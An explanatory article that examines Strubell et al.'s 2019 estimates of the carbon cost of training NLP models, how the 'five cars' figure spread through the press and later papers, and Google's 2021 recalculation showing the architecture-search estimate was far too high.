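# Strubell et al.'s carbon estimates for training large NLP models and their critics

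## What did the 2019 paper calculate, and how?

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated the electricity used, carbon emitted and money spent in building models for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, including translation and question answering. The three computer scientists, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, presented the six-page paper that summer in Florence at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Its best-known figure is 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of emissions from a single Google project. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues found that this figure was far too high.

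The authors were writing for their own field and criticising its habits. Strubell took a doctorate at Amherst in 2019 and now teaches at Carnegie Mellon, according to the university's profile page, *Emma Strubell*. The authors noted that a decade earlier, most NLP models could be trained on an ordinary laptop or server. By 2019 the most accurate ones needed several specialised chips running for days or weeks, and as far as the authors knew, nobody had analysed how much computing went into developing and tuning them.

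The models in the 2019 paper are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers in many small steps, each using a batch of example text. A training run is one complete fitting of one model to its data. Researchers do this on GPUs, which are general graphics processors, or on TPUs, which are Google's own AI chips. Building a model usually takes many training runs, because researchers also have to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers or the size of each step. Trying out different values for them is called tuning. Development cost covers all the trial runs, tuning and failed attempts before the final run.

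Emissions here are in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as all the greenhouse gases emitted. Converting a chip's electricity use to CO2e takes two factors. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so at a PUE of 1.5, every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another half a kilowatt-hour, mainly for cooling. Carbon intensity is the CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

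### From watts to pounds

Strubell and colleagues chose four well-known models whose code was free to download. The Transformer, from 2017, is a translation model whose design underlies most of the others. ELMo and BERT turn text into numerical representations that other programs can use. GPT-2 was then OpenAI's newest language model. The researchers ran models on their own machines with the default settings, for a day at most, while software repeatedly sampled the power draw of the GPU and the main processor. They did not train any model to completion, so they relied on the training times and hardware that the models' makers had reported (for GPT-2, on Reddit) to determine the length of a full run.

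The energy formula adds up the average draw in watts of the main processors (p_c), the memory (p_r) and the GPUs (p_g each, for g of them), and multiplies the sum by the hours of training, t, and by the PUE:

energy in kWh = 1.58 × t × (p_c + p_r + g × p_g) ÷ 1,000

The 1.58 is the average PUE for data centres worldwide in 2018, from an industry survey. A second formula multiplies the result by 0.954, the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure for the average pounds of CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour of American electricity (about 0.43 kg).

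For example, the Transformer's developers trained its larger version, "Transformer (big)", for 84 hours on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. Strubell et al. estimated that such a machine draws 1,515 watts, or 127 kWh over 84 hours. Multiplying by the PUE gives 201 kWh, and applying the carbon factor gives 192 pounds (87 kg) of CO2e. That is about a tenth of the 1,984 pounds the paper gives for one passenger's trip between New York and San Francisco.

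Every stage of the calculation involved approximation. Strubell et al. measured power on a single Nvidia Titan X (for ELMo, on three GTX 1080 Ti cards), so the wattages listed for P100 and V100 machines are based on measurements from a different chip. They used the average carbon intensity of American electricity because Amazon, the most popular cloud provider, had a similar energy mix. According to figures from Greenpeace, Amazon drew 17% of its electricity from renewable sources, the same share as the United States as a whole, with a broadly similar mix of gas, coal and nuclear power. Google's renewable share in the same table was 56% and Microsoft's 32%. The American average was therefore a fair guess for a researcher renting from Amazon, but a much weaker one for work done inside Google.

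Strubell et al. also calculated a low and a high price for each job at cloud rental rates. The low price assumes cheaper capacity that the provider can take back at any time, and the high price assumes ordinary on-demand rental.

| Model | Hardware | Hours | Electricity with overhead (kWh) | CO2e (pounds) | Cloud price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (base) | 8 P100 GPUs | 12 | 27 | 26 | $41–140 |
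| Transformer (big) | 8 P100 GPUs | 84 | 201 | 192 | $289–981 |
| ELMo | 3 P100 GPUs | 336 | 275 | 262 | $433–1,472 |
| BERT (base) | 64 V100 GPUs | 79 | 1,507 | 1,438 | $3,751–12,571 |
| BERT (base) | 16 TPU v2 | 96 | blank | blank | $2,074–6,912 |
| GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | blank | blank | $12,902–43,008 |
| Architecture search | 8 P100 GPUs | 274,120 | 656,347 | 626,155 | $942,973–3,201,722 |
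| Architecture search | 1 TPU v2 | 32,623 | blank | blank | $44,055–146,848 |

The blanks are there because no public information existed on how much power a TPU draws. GPT-2, the largest of the four models at 1.5 billion parameters, therefore has a price but no carbon figure. Of the ordinary training runs with a carbon figure, BERT's was the highest, and Strubell et al. compared it to a flight across the United States. The figures in the last two rows are far larger.

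### The architecture search

In neural architecture search (NAS), a program trains many candidate model designs and keeps the best. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used a form of NAS modelled on evolution. The program started with a population of designs seeded with the Transformer, made randomly changed copies of those that did well, trained the copies and discarded the weak ones. It also stopped training early for candidates that lagged, and more than 13,000 of the roughly 15,000 candidates never got past the first such check. The whole search took 979 million training steps and produced a translation model called the Evolved Transformer.

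So and colleagues published the number of steps but no electricity figure. Strubell and colleagues therefore converted the steps to hours. A full training run in this setting is 300,000 steps, so 979 million steps equal about 3,263 full runs. At the 84 hours that Transformer (big) needs on eight P100s, that is 274,120 hours, or 31 years on one eight-GPU machine. The 2019 paper gives the total hours but not the rate behind them. Patterson and colleagues later wrote out the calculation with the 84-hour rate and got the same 626,155 pounds. The rest of the calculation repeats the one for Transformer (big), with the same 1,515 watts and the same two factors.

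The TPU row describes the same search on the kind of chip Google used. So and colleagues had reported that one TPU v2 runs 300,000 steps in 10 hours, and 3,263 runs at that speed take about 32,630 hours. (The printed 32,623 looks like a typo for 32,633, since the dollar amounts beside it match 32,633.) Renting TPUs for the search would have cost at most $147,000, compared with as much as $3.2 million for GPUs. This more than twentyfold difference might have led a careful reader to question the GPU row even in 2019.

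Strubell et al. used the cheaper row, the one for TPUs, when they judged whether the search was worthwhile. The search had raised the best score on an English-to-German translation test by 0.1 BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's output matches human translations. They considered this a poor return on at least $150,000 of computing and "non-trivial carbon emissions". Their only carbon figure for the search, however, was for GPUs, on which nobody had run it.

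The "five cars" comparison comes from the table on the paper's first page, which lists the estimates beside familiar sources of emissions, though the phrase itself appears nowhere in the paper. The table gives 11,023 pounds of CO2e a year for the average person, 36,156 a year for the average American, and 126,000 for the average car over its lifetime, including fuel. The estimate for neural architecture search, 626,155 pounds, is 4.97 times the figure for the car. It appears under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", on an indented line labeled "w/ neural architecture search", below the 192 pounds for Transformer (big).

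### The authors' own logs

The same table also lists 39 pounds for training an "NLP pipeline" once, and 78,468 pounds (36 metric tons) with tuning and experimentation. Strubell and McCallum had built this pipeline, a model called LISA, the year before with three other researchers. *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling* (Strubell, Verga and colleagues, 2018) describes how LISA works out who did what to whom in a sentence, and also labels parts of speech and grammatical structure. The model is built on the Transformer, and the paper won a best-paper award at EMNLP, another large NLP conference.

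For LISA, the authors had logs of every job, so they did not need to reconstruct running times. Over 172 days, the project ran 123 small hyperparameter searches, totaling 4,789 jobs. The shortest job lasted three minutes, indicating a crash, and the longest lasted nine days. Together, the jobs used 9,998 days of GPU time (about 27 years), equivalent to roughly 60 GPUs running around the clock for six months.

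| LISA | GPU hours | Cloud price | Electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 120 | $52–175 | $5 |
| Tuning for a new dataset (24 jobs) | 2,880 | $1,238–4,205 | $118 |
| Whole project (4,789 jobs) | 239,942 | $103,000–350,000 | $9,870 |

The carbon figure follows from the last column. At the assumed price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, $9,870 buys about 82,000 kWh, and multiplying that by 0.954 pounds per kWh gives the 78,468 pounds. This figure is also partly an estimate, because the authors used a national average for carbon and priced the project as if it had run on P100s, when it had run on a mixture of older cards. But the hours were recorded, and an error in the hours can change an estimate of this kind by a factor of ten or more, much more than a mistaken wattage or PUE would. For the architecture search, outsiders inferred the hours from a count of steps and a guess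 at the speed of each step.

LISA is also better evidence for Strubell and colleagues' main point, that the final training run is a small part of the computing a project uses. The whole project used 2,000 times as much computing as one run. They also wrote that training and development probably make up a substantial share of many NLP researchers' emissions, and LISA supports this reasonably well. Split evenly among its five authors, the project's 78,468 pounds of emissions come to about 15,700 each, a little over 40% of what an average American is responsible for in a year. It is harder to say how typical LISA was. Strubell and colleagues called it representative, but it is a single, prize-winning project.

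### What the authors asked for

The paper ends with three recommendations, and only the last is mainly about energy. The first is that researchers who propose a new model should report its training time and its sensitivity to hyperparameters, so that others can tell whether they could afford to retrain it. Doing this properly would require a measure of training time that does not depend on the hardware, such as the number of arithmetic operations until the model stops improving, and a standard measure of sensitivity, such as how much results vary across the settings tried. Strubell et al. added that reports of tuning time could also reveal cases where researchers had tuned their own model at length and the rival model hardly at all.

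The second recommendation is fair access to computing for academics. Most of the models in the study came from outside universities, and the authors worried that people with good ideas but no large budget would have to work on something else, while groups that already had money attracted more. They proposed a shared, government-funded computing centre and used LISA to show that it would save money. A server with eight GPUs cost about $20,000 at the time, so the 58 or so GPUs that the project kept busy would have cost $145,000 to buy, plus electricity. They estimated that this was about half the on-demand cloud price, and the machines could be reused for the next project.

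Third, they wanted researchers in industry and universities to prioritize efficient hardware and algorithms. Most NLP researchers tuned their models by grid search, which tries every combination of a list of settings, although random and Bayesian search were known to find good settings in fewer attempts. Software for those methods existed but did not fit well with the popular programming tools. The authors made the fairly modest suggestion of integrating them better, which they thought could notably reduce costs.

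Strubell and colleagues also anticipated the objection that data centres can run on clean power. They wrote that the electricity in many places was not carbon-neutral, and that renewable power was limited where it existed, so the energy used for a neural network might do more good heating a family's home.

### The 2020 revision

Within a year, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum halved every carbon figure for the models in a shorter paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research* (2020). They replaced 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour with 0.477 because more recent reports put Amazon's share of renewable energy at 50% instead of 17%. The estimate for Transformer (big) fell from 192 pounds to 96, for BERT from 1,438 to 719, and for the architecture search from 626,155 to 313,078 (142 metric tons), or about the lifetime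 emissions of two and a half cars.

Halving the factor was a rough adjustment and probably too large. The old factor was an average over all American electricity, of which 17% was already renewable. The authors said they were assuming that half of Amazon's power was renewable and that the rest had the same mix as America's non-renewable power. On that assumption, the factor should have been about 0.57, and the estimate for the search would have been around 377,000 pounds.

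They kept the PUE of 1.58 but gave a new reason for it. They acknowledged in a footnote that many cloud providers reported values below 1.2, but GPUs can give off up to 66% more heat than ordinary processors, so they "split the difference". This reasoning is not very convincing, because a chip that gives off more heat has also drawn more electricity. PUE is the ratio of a data center's total electricity use to the electricity used by its computing equipment, so hotter chips do not by themselves raise it.

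The revision also added a fourth recommendation, that researchers find out what kind of power plant supplies their computing, and pointed them to an online calculator that estimates emissions by provider and region. The authors noted that Google bought enough renewable energy to match all of its consumption but still used some fossil power at certain times and places, and did not publish how much. The running times, including the 274,120 hours for the search, did not change from 2019.

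## How did one figure come to stand for the cost of training any AI model?

The search estimate reached the public through Twitter. According to *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), one of the 2019 paper's authors tweeted the table from its first page, people shared the tweet widely, and news outlets including Forbes covered the story. Strubell is one of the four authors of this account, so it is well informed but not neutral. They point out that the 2019 paper was written for specialists, who would have known how narrow the estimate was.

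The table's labels contributed to the confusion. Its caption describes the figures as emissions from "training common NLP models", yet two of the four amounts under "Training one model (GPU)" are for whole projects, the development of LISA and Google's architecture search. The ordinary training runs of ELMo and BERT appear only in a later table. Anyone who saw just the tweet could easily have taken 626,155 pounds for the emissions from one run. Since the search was equal to 3,263 full runs, that reading overstated the emissions more than three thousandfold, even if the estimate for the search was correct.

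### The press in 2019

On June 6, 2019, MIT Technology Review published an article by Karen Hao under a headline that equated training "a single AI model" with the lifetime emissions of five cars. Hao began by writing that the researchers had performed a life cycle assessment of several common large models and found that training could emit more than 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent. But a life cycle assessment would include making the chips, and Strubell and colleagues counted only electricity. Their highest figure for training any of the common models was 1,438 pounds, for BERT.

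Hao explained the matter well later in the article, which describes how the researchers measured power, presents neural architecture search as exhaustive trial and error with little benefit, and puts BERT's emissions at roughly 1,400 pounds. A reader who got that far could have worked out that the number in the opening was over 400 times the emissions of the highest-emitting ordinary run. On the magazine's website, a subscriber-only notice now appears after the third paragraph, before these details.

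Other outlets repeated the comparison to five cars but left out most of the explanation. New Scientist's *Creating an AI can be five times worse for the planet* (2019) gave 284 metric tons as the most that "training a single AI" might emit. The Outline applied the comparison to "just one AI model", although Ananya Ganesh told its reporter that she and her coauthors had mainly hoped to start a conversation about efficiency. *AI's Steep Energy Cost*, from the teaching company deeplearning.ai, attributed the five cars' worth of emissions to "the latest language models", but a few lines later gave the paper's figure of 26 pounds for the smaller Transformer. A year later, MIT's *Shrinking Deep Learning's Carbon Footprint* gave 626,000 pounds as the emissions from training "a large deep-learning model". On Boing Boing's forum (2019), a reader complained that the site had paired the five cars with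 78,000 pounds, which is the figure for LISA and, by the paper's own table, about three-fifths of one car's lifetime emissions.

An early objection came from the founder of Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training experiments. In the company's post *Deep Learning and Climate Change*, the founder called the paper "thoughtful and measured" but was angry about the coverage. One article had reported that "average, off-the-shelf" deep learning software could emit over 626,000 pounds, which the founder called "an egregious misinterpretation". The search was far beyond what almost anyone did in 2019. The founder's example of a more typical job was training a standard image-recognition network, which takes about 40 GPU hours and 10 kWh and emits about 10 pounds of CO2, as much as running central air conditioning for two or three hours.

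The founder also tried to estimate the most power the whole field could use. If 100,000 practitioners each ran eight GPUs around the clock, they would draw about 200 megawatts, which the founder compared to keeping a Boeing 747 in the air. The estimate is rough, and the founder warned that the big laboratories used far more than eight GPUs and that demand was growing fast. The founder also had a commercial interest, since the company sells a way to avoid repeating training runs. But the complaint about the headlines was sound, and it needed no information from inside Google, because the founder accepted the figure of 626,155 pounds and objected only to what journalists had applied it to.

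### What *Green AI* took from the paper

Some researchers took up the argument without repeating the famous number. In July 2019, *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), by four researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, urged the field to judge research by its efficiency as well as its accuracy. It cited Strubell and colleagues for the point that ever heavier computing harms the environment and shuts out researchers without much money, and argued that this held across machine learning. It did not use the car comparison, and its main statistic was that the computing used for the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018.

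They gave the name Red AI to research that seeks record accuracy through massive computing power, "essentially 'buying' stronger results". Green AI is research that produces new results without raising the computing cost, and ideally lowers it. Their formula for the cost of a result, R, is a simple product:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the cost of processing one example, D the size of the training dataset, and H the number of experiments run to tune the model. Doubling any of the three doubles the cost. For LISA, H was 4,789, which is why the project cost so much more than a single run. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that the formula is a simplification, since experiments differ in cost and training may pass over the same data several times. It still helps explain the error in the architecture search estimate. Google published the number of training steps, which covers D and H together,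 but outsiders had to guess E, and most of the error came from that guess.

The paper also looked for a way to measure the resources used in training that does not depend on hardware, a problem Strubell and colleagues had left open. Carbon emissions depend on the local power grid, so the same experiment can produce different emissions in different places or at different times. Electricity use and running time vary with the chips. The number of parameters is the same on any hardware, but two models with the same number can do very different amounts of work. For example, AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has more parameters than its successor ResNet but needs far fewer operations per image. Schwartz and colleagues therefore proposed counting floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer carries out to produce the result. Researchers can calculate this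 number from the model's design, and it is the same on any machine.

Such a count leaves out the energy that memory uses, and two programs for the same model may do different amounts of work. Converting it into pounds of CO2 also requires knowing the chip, the data centre and the grid. Still, if Google had published the count for its search, nobody would have had to guess how much work each step involved.

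To gauge how much researchers cared about efficiency, Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted each paper's claimed main contribution. Accuracy was the target in 90% of papers from ACL, the language conference where Strubell presented, 80% from NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference, and 75% from CVPR, a computer vision conference. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a new efficiency result. With roughly 20 papers per conference, one paper shifts a percentage by about five points, which is too little to change the overall tilt toward accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues wanted efficient research to be a respected option, but they did not want to forbid computationally intensive research, which they said had taught the field a great deal.

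### The figure in *Stochastic Parrots*

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) relied on the search estimate much more directly. The paper criticizes very large language models for their biased and undocumented training data and for the risk that people mistake fluent text for understanding. It discusses their environmental impact first, starting with Strubell's numbers.

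They compare the 5 metric tons of CO2 that an average person is responsible for each year with 284 metric tons for a Transformer (big) "with neural architecture search". They name the search but do not explain that it trains thousands of candidates, and they write that Strubell and her co-authors "trained" the model this way, although Google ran the search. They also omit the figure of 192 pounds for training the same model once, which would have given readers a sense of scale.

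Bender and colleagues also cite the comparison between BERT and a flight across America. The original compared emissions, but they compare energy and give no amount. They also report that a gain of 0.1 BLEU in translation quality cost $150,000 in computing. The 2019 paper had paired a price for TPUs with a carbon figure for GPUs, and Bender and colleagues repeat this mismatch without noticing it.

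"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" added the argument that the people who benefit from large language models are mostly not the people harmed by climate change. It asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives, which is likely to be underwater by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Even in rich countries, the paper argued, the benefits go mainly to people who can afford a smart speaker and whose accent the device recognizes. It also noted that running a widely used model may eventually consume far more energy than training it.

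It is fair to ask who bears the harm from carbon emissions even when they are small, but the question's urgency depends on how large they are. The only tonnage the section gives for any model is 284 metric tons.

### Google's objections and Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru then co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and several of her co-authors also worked at Google. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that in November 2020 a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru offered to take her own name off if Google disclosed who had reviewed the work and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she would leave once her team was stable. Kacholia rejected the offer and wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google maintains that she resigned.

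Google objected in part to the environmental section. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, wrote to staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", partly because it ignored newer work on making language models more energy-efficient. According to Simonite, Dean repeated this so often that some colleagues joked that an objection to "Parrots section three" would be on his tombstone. *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that the draft did mention several efforts to shrink models and the computing they require, but argued that these had not gone far enough. Bender said she was open to adding references, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

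According to these reports, Dean complained about missing references but did not dispute the figure of 284 metric tons. Missing references alone seem unlikely to end a career at Google. Simonite could not establish who had decided to block the paper or why, but one employee said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, pointed to the company's commercial stake in BERT, which helped run its search engine and worked best on chips that Google rents out.

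The dispute also publicized the search estimate a second time. The MIT Technology Review article correctly attributed the 626,155 pounds to one kind of architecture search, but then told readers to treat both this number and BERT's as minimums, "the cost of training a model one time through". That description fits BERT but is badly wrong for the search estimate, which already included the retraining. In The Conversation's *It takes a lot of energy for machines to learn*, an AI researcher explaining the dispute wrote that training "an AI model" emits as much as building and driving five cars. Kahn cited only BERT's 1,438 pounds, the more sensible choice for an article about language models.

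### A $100 billion model

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) used Strubell's conversion method to reach an even more striking number. For *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, they collected 1,058 papers and examined how much more computing each improvement had required. Their main case was ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. The best system at the time had an error rate of 11.5%, and they calculated that reaching 5% would take about 100,000 times as much computing and emit some 10 billion pounds of CO2 (4.5 million metric tons). In a magazine version, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), they described this as a model that would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month, and they credited the "important work" done at Amherst.

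The mistake in the search estimate does not seem to affect the New York comparison. Thompson and colleagues used the 2019 paper's conversion from computing to carbon and dollars. For an eight-GPU machine, the carbon rate is about 0.29 pounds per GPU hour whether calculated from the search or from the plain Transformer, so the mistaken running time cancels out. The comparison still depends on the 2019 paper's assumptions about chips, data centres and the power grid.

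The projection is so large because of the exponent relating computing to performance. Thompson and colleagues found that computing, by one measure, had grown with the ninth power of performance, so that halving the error takes about 500 times as much computing. With a cruder measure, based on the hardware used and the hours it ran, the exponent was about 14, which fits the 100,000-fold increase. At the ninth power, the same improvement would take about 1,800 times the computing, and the price would be nearer $2 billion than $100 billion. They also fitted an exponential curve, which matched the past data about equally well and gave 10^19 pounds of CO2 for the same 5% target, roughly the mass of the Earth's atmosphere.

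Thompson and colleagues said that nobody would actually do this. They expected researchers to find more efficient methods or give up, and they offered the projection as a measure of how much efficiency had to improve. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, a survey of ways to cut training costs, repeats the projection without this caveat, saying in one sentence that reducing the error to 5% by 2025 would produce as many emissions as New York City does in a month (*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022)).

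The mistake in the search estimate does appear elsewhere in the 2020 paper. Thompson and colleagues write that the Evolved Transformer "used more than 2 million GPU hours" and cost millions of dollars. That matches Strubell's hypothetical of eight GPUs running for 274,120 hours, or 2.19 million GPU hours. Strubell's figure was an estimate for hardware that Google did not use, but Thompson and colleagues present it as the search's actual usage.

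### Still in circulation

The comparison to five cars stayed in use after Patterson and colleagues published their correction in 2021. Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles, published up to April 11, 2025, that came up in a Google News search for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Nine of them repeated the claim that training a large language model emits as much as five cars do in their lifetimes. The study was mainly about a different figure, the energy used by a single ChatGPT request, so the count doesn't measure how often journalists writing about training use the comparison. Still, these articles were about a chatbot and appeared six years after the original estimate, which was for a search for a better translation model.

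Andy Masley, a blogger who opposes much of the environmental criticism of data centres, argued in 2026 that the correction never got as much attention as the original figure. By his count, the 2019 paper had 2,730 citations and the correction 1,613, while the press had "barely covered" the correction. The citation counts suggest that researchers did notice the correction, especially since it had two fewer years to collect citations. Masley names outlets that promoted the original figure, including one that used it again in November 2025, but he does not count how many reported the correction. His claim about the press is plausible, and the nine articles are consistent with it.

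Masley assigns a large role to *Stochastic Parrots*, which has more than 13,600 citations, and says that it treats Strubell's numbers as typical of training a language model. This is a little harsh, since the paper names the search and mentions BERT straight afterwards, but a hurried reader could easily get that impression. He also cites "The Carbon Impact of Artificial Intelligence", which converted the search estimate into 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing. The comparison works only for one passenger's share of each flight, which the phrase does not make clear.

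He overstates the case when he suggests that the whole idea of AI as uniquely bad for the environment came from this one error. Schwartz and colleagues argued from the growth of computing, and Thompson and colleagues from the increasing amount of computing needed for each improvement. Neither argument depends on the search estimate.

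## Was the architecture search estimate wrong, and by how much?

The estimate was far too high. In April 2021, Patterson and colleagues put the architecture search's emissions at 3.2 metric tons of CO2e instead of 284. That is about 6% of one car's lifetime emissions, rather than five cars' worth. The nine authors included David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le, who had run the search, and Jeff Dean, whose role in the Gebru dispute Fortune (2021) recalled. Google had a reason to want a low number, but the largest part of the correction rests on details that So, Liang and Le had published in 2019, which anyone can check.

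### What the search ran

The search by So and colleagues used 270 workers, each with a single TPU v2 chip. Every candidate was trained for 60,000 steps. After the first 5,000 candidates, the program set a hurdle at the population's average score, and later candidates had to beat it to get another 60,000 steps. After 5,000 more, it added a second hurdle, and candidates that also beat that one got a further 120,000 steps. Giving all 15,000 candidates the full 240,000 steps would have taken 3.6 billion steps instead of 979 million. The team then trained the 20 best designs for 300,000 steps each and kept the best one.

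Strubell and colleagues used the right number of steps, but they overestimated the work in each one. In a step, a model processes one batch of text. In their 2019 estimate, they treated all 979 million steps as if each one trained Transformer (big) on eight P100 GPUs. The developers of that model had split each batch across the eight chips, with 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) on each. A candidate in Google's search had only one chip, so its batch was an eighth of the size. The candidates were also about as big as Transformer (base), with roughly 60 million parameters instead of the big model's 210 million.

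Patterson and colleagues call the smaller setup a "proxy task", meaning a version of the training job that takes less compute but is good enough to compare candidates. The term is confusing because So and colleagues had written that they could not find an adequate proxy task. They had tried training on part of the data and stopping very early, but neither predicted well how a candidate would do on the full job. Their abstract says they searched "directly" on the "computationally expensive" translation task. Anyone who checked their paper for a smaller substitute would therefore have read that there was none. But So and colleagues were referring to the data and the length of training, while Patterson and colleagues used the term for a smaller model and batch.

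### From 284 metric tons to 3.2

Correcting for the smaller batch divides the estimate by eight. Correcting for the smaller model divides it by a further 2.33, because published training times on eight P100s were 84 hours per 300,000 steps for Transformer (big) and 12 hours per 100,000 for Transformer (base). Together, the corrections reduce the estimate by a factor of 18.7, to about 117,000 hours on a single P100. At the wattage, PUE and carbon intensity in the 2019 paper, the search would have emitted 33,544 pounds of CO2e, or 15.2 metric tons.

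This is still a hypothetical figure, since Google ran the search on TPUs at its data centre in Georgia. A TPU v2 did the same work in 3.6 times fewer hours. Patterson and colleagues measured its draw at 208 watts, including its share of the surrounding machine, compared with the 189 watts that the 2019 paper had estimated per P100. The energy saving was therefore 3.3 times. The data centre's PUE was 1.10 instead of 1.58. Their final calculation takes 200 chips running for 6.8 days, or 32,640 chip hours:

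32,640 hours × 208 watts × 1.10 ÷ 1,000 = 7,468 kWh

7,468 kWh × 0.431 kg per kWh = 3,219 kg of CO2e

| Change to the 2019 calculation | Divides the estimate by | Result (metric tons CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 284 |
| One chip per candidate instead of eight | 8 | 35.5 |
| Smaller model | 2.33 | 15.2 |
| TPU v2 instead of P100 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.44 | 3.2 |

The table leaves out clean energy because it made almost no difference. The Georgia data centre's electricity emitted 0.431 kg per kWh in the month of the search, close to the American average that Strubell and colleagues had used (0.433 kg), although that average was a doubtful guess for Google as a whole. Patterson and colleagues estimated that running the search again in Iowa, where Google buys a lot of wind power, would reduce its emissions to 0.6 metric tons.

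Patterson and colleagues call 3.2 metric tons the "actual" emissions, but that figure seems to be partly a reconstruction too. It assumes 200 chips running for 6.8 days, whereas David So and colleagues reported 270 workers for the main search. The 6.8 days matches the time 979 million steps would take on 200 chips at the published speed of 10 hours per 300,000 steps, so it probably comes from that calculation and not from a log. The number of chips doesn't affect the emissions if the total chip-hours are right, and the power figure is a measurement.

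### The clue in the 2019 table

Strubell and colleagues had the correct speed available to them. They based the TPU row of their table on Google's "base model", and the row's total hours are almost identical to Google's. For the GPU row they used the big model on eight chips instead, so the two rows describe different amounts of work.

A reader could have spotted the error by comparing the hours. The GPU row's 2.19 million P100 hours would make one TPU as fast as 67 P100s. The published training times for the smaller model give a ratio of 3.6, and Patterson and colleagues measured 4.3 for Transformer (big). Dividing 67 by 3.6 gives 18.7, the full error in the estimated amount of work.

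The GPU row's price was too high by the same factor. Dividing its range of $942,973 to $3,201,722 by 18.7 gives about $51,000 to $172,000, close to the TPU row's $44,000 to $147,000. Some later researchers used the lower price. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), which proposed a search method costing about $1,250 per run, gave the cost of Google's search as up to $150,000.

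If Strubell et al. had estimated the TPU row's missing carbon figure by assuming that a TPU drew as much power as a P100, and had kept their PUE and carbon intensity, they would have gotten about 9,300 pounds (4.2 metric tons), only about 30% above Google's later figure. Leaving the cell blank was more cautious, but it left readers with only the figure from the row with the mistake.

### 18.7, 88 or 120,000 times too high?

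The factor of 18.7 covers only the misreading of the search. It is the fairest measure of the 2019 paper's mistake, because Strubell et al. had said they were assuming P100s and an average data centre. The factor of 88 also includes Google's faster chips and more efficient data centre, so it is the right one for comparing 284 metric tons with what Google emitted. Google's *How we’re minimizing AI’s carbon footprint* rounded the factor of 88 up to "nearly 100 times".

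The next year, Patterson (2022) reported a much larger factor in *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training*, writing that some papers had overstated the emissions from training the Evolved Transformer by 120,000 times. Training the finished model once takes 120 TPU hours, costs $40 and emits 2.4 kg, and the 284 metric tons estimated for the whole search is about 120,000 times as much. Strubell and colleagues did not confuse the two, though the labels in their first table made the mistake easy. Later authors mistook the whole search for one training run, including Thompson and colleagues, who gave a figure of two million GPU hours.

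A change in accounting also inflates the factor of 120,000. The 2.4 kg is what remains after subtracting the clean electricity that Google bought on the same local grid in the same hour. The gross figure is 14.3 kg. The 284 metric tons is also a gross figure, so 14.3 kg is the better comparison, and it gives a factor of about 20,000.

The same problem affects Patterson's statement that the search emitted about 1,300 times as much as training the model it found. That ratio compares emissions from the search in Georgia, where Google had no clean power to subtract, with net emissions from training in Iowa. The ratio is about 225 in gross emissions and about 270 in chip hours.

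### Where the 2019 paper was too low

For an ordinary training run, the recalculation raised the 2019 figure. Patterson and colleagues at Google measured 296 watts per P100 when training Transformer (big), compared with the 189 watts Strubell and colleagues had estimated. One run in an average American data centre therefore emits 136 kg of CO2e rather than 87 kg. The Google measurement included everything in the rack, such as fans, power supplies and the network switch. Patterson and colleagues also suspected that Nvidia's measuring tool had sampled the power too rarely.

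If the wattage was too low for one run, it was probably too low for the search as well. Patterson and colleagues found an average of 271 watts per P100 across several jobs, including the search. At that rate, running the search on P100s in an average data centre would have emitted about 22 metric tons instead of 15, and the published estimate would be about 13 times too high instead of 18.7. The factor of 88 stays the same because it is the ratio of the published figure to the TPU run's emissions.

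### Did the search pay for itself?

Patterson and colleagues also argued that a search is a one-time cost. They compared it to using a supercomputer to design a more efficient LED bulb: nobody would add the simulation's emissions to every bulb, and the savings from the bulbs can offset them. Their example is Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that used the Evolved Transformer, the design the search produced. Training Meena emitted 96 metric tons, and they say the ordinary Transformer would have emitted 48.5 more, a difference 15 times as large as the search's emissions. Meena also contradicts Masley's remark that nobody ended up using the model from the search.

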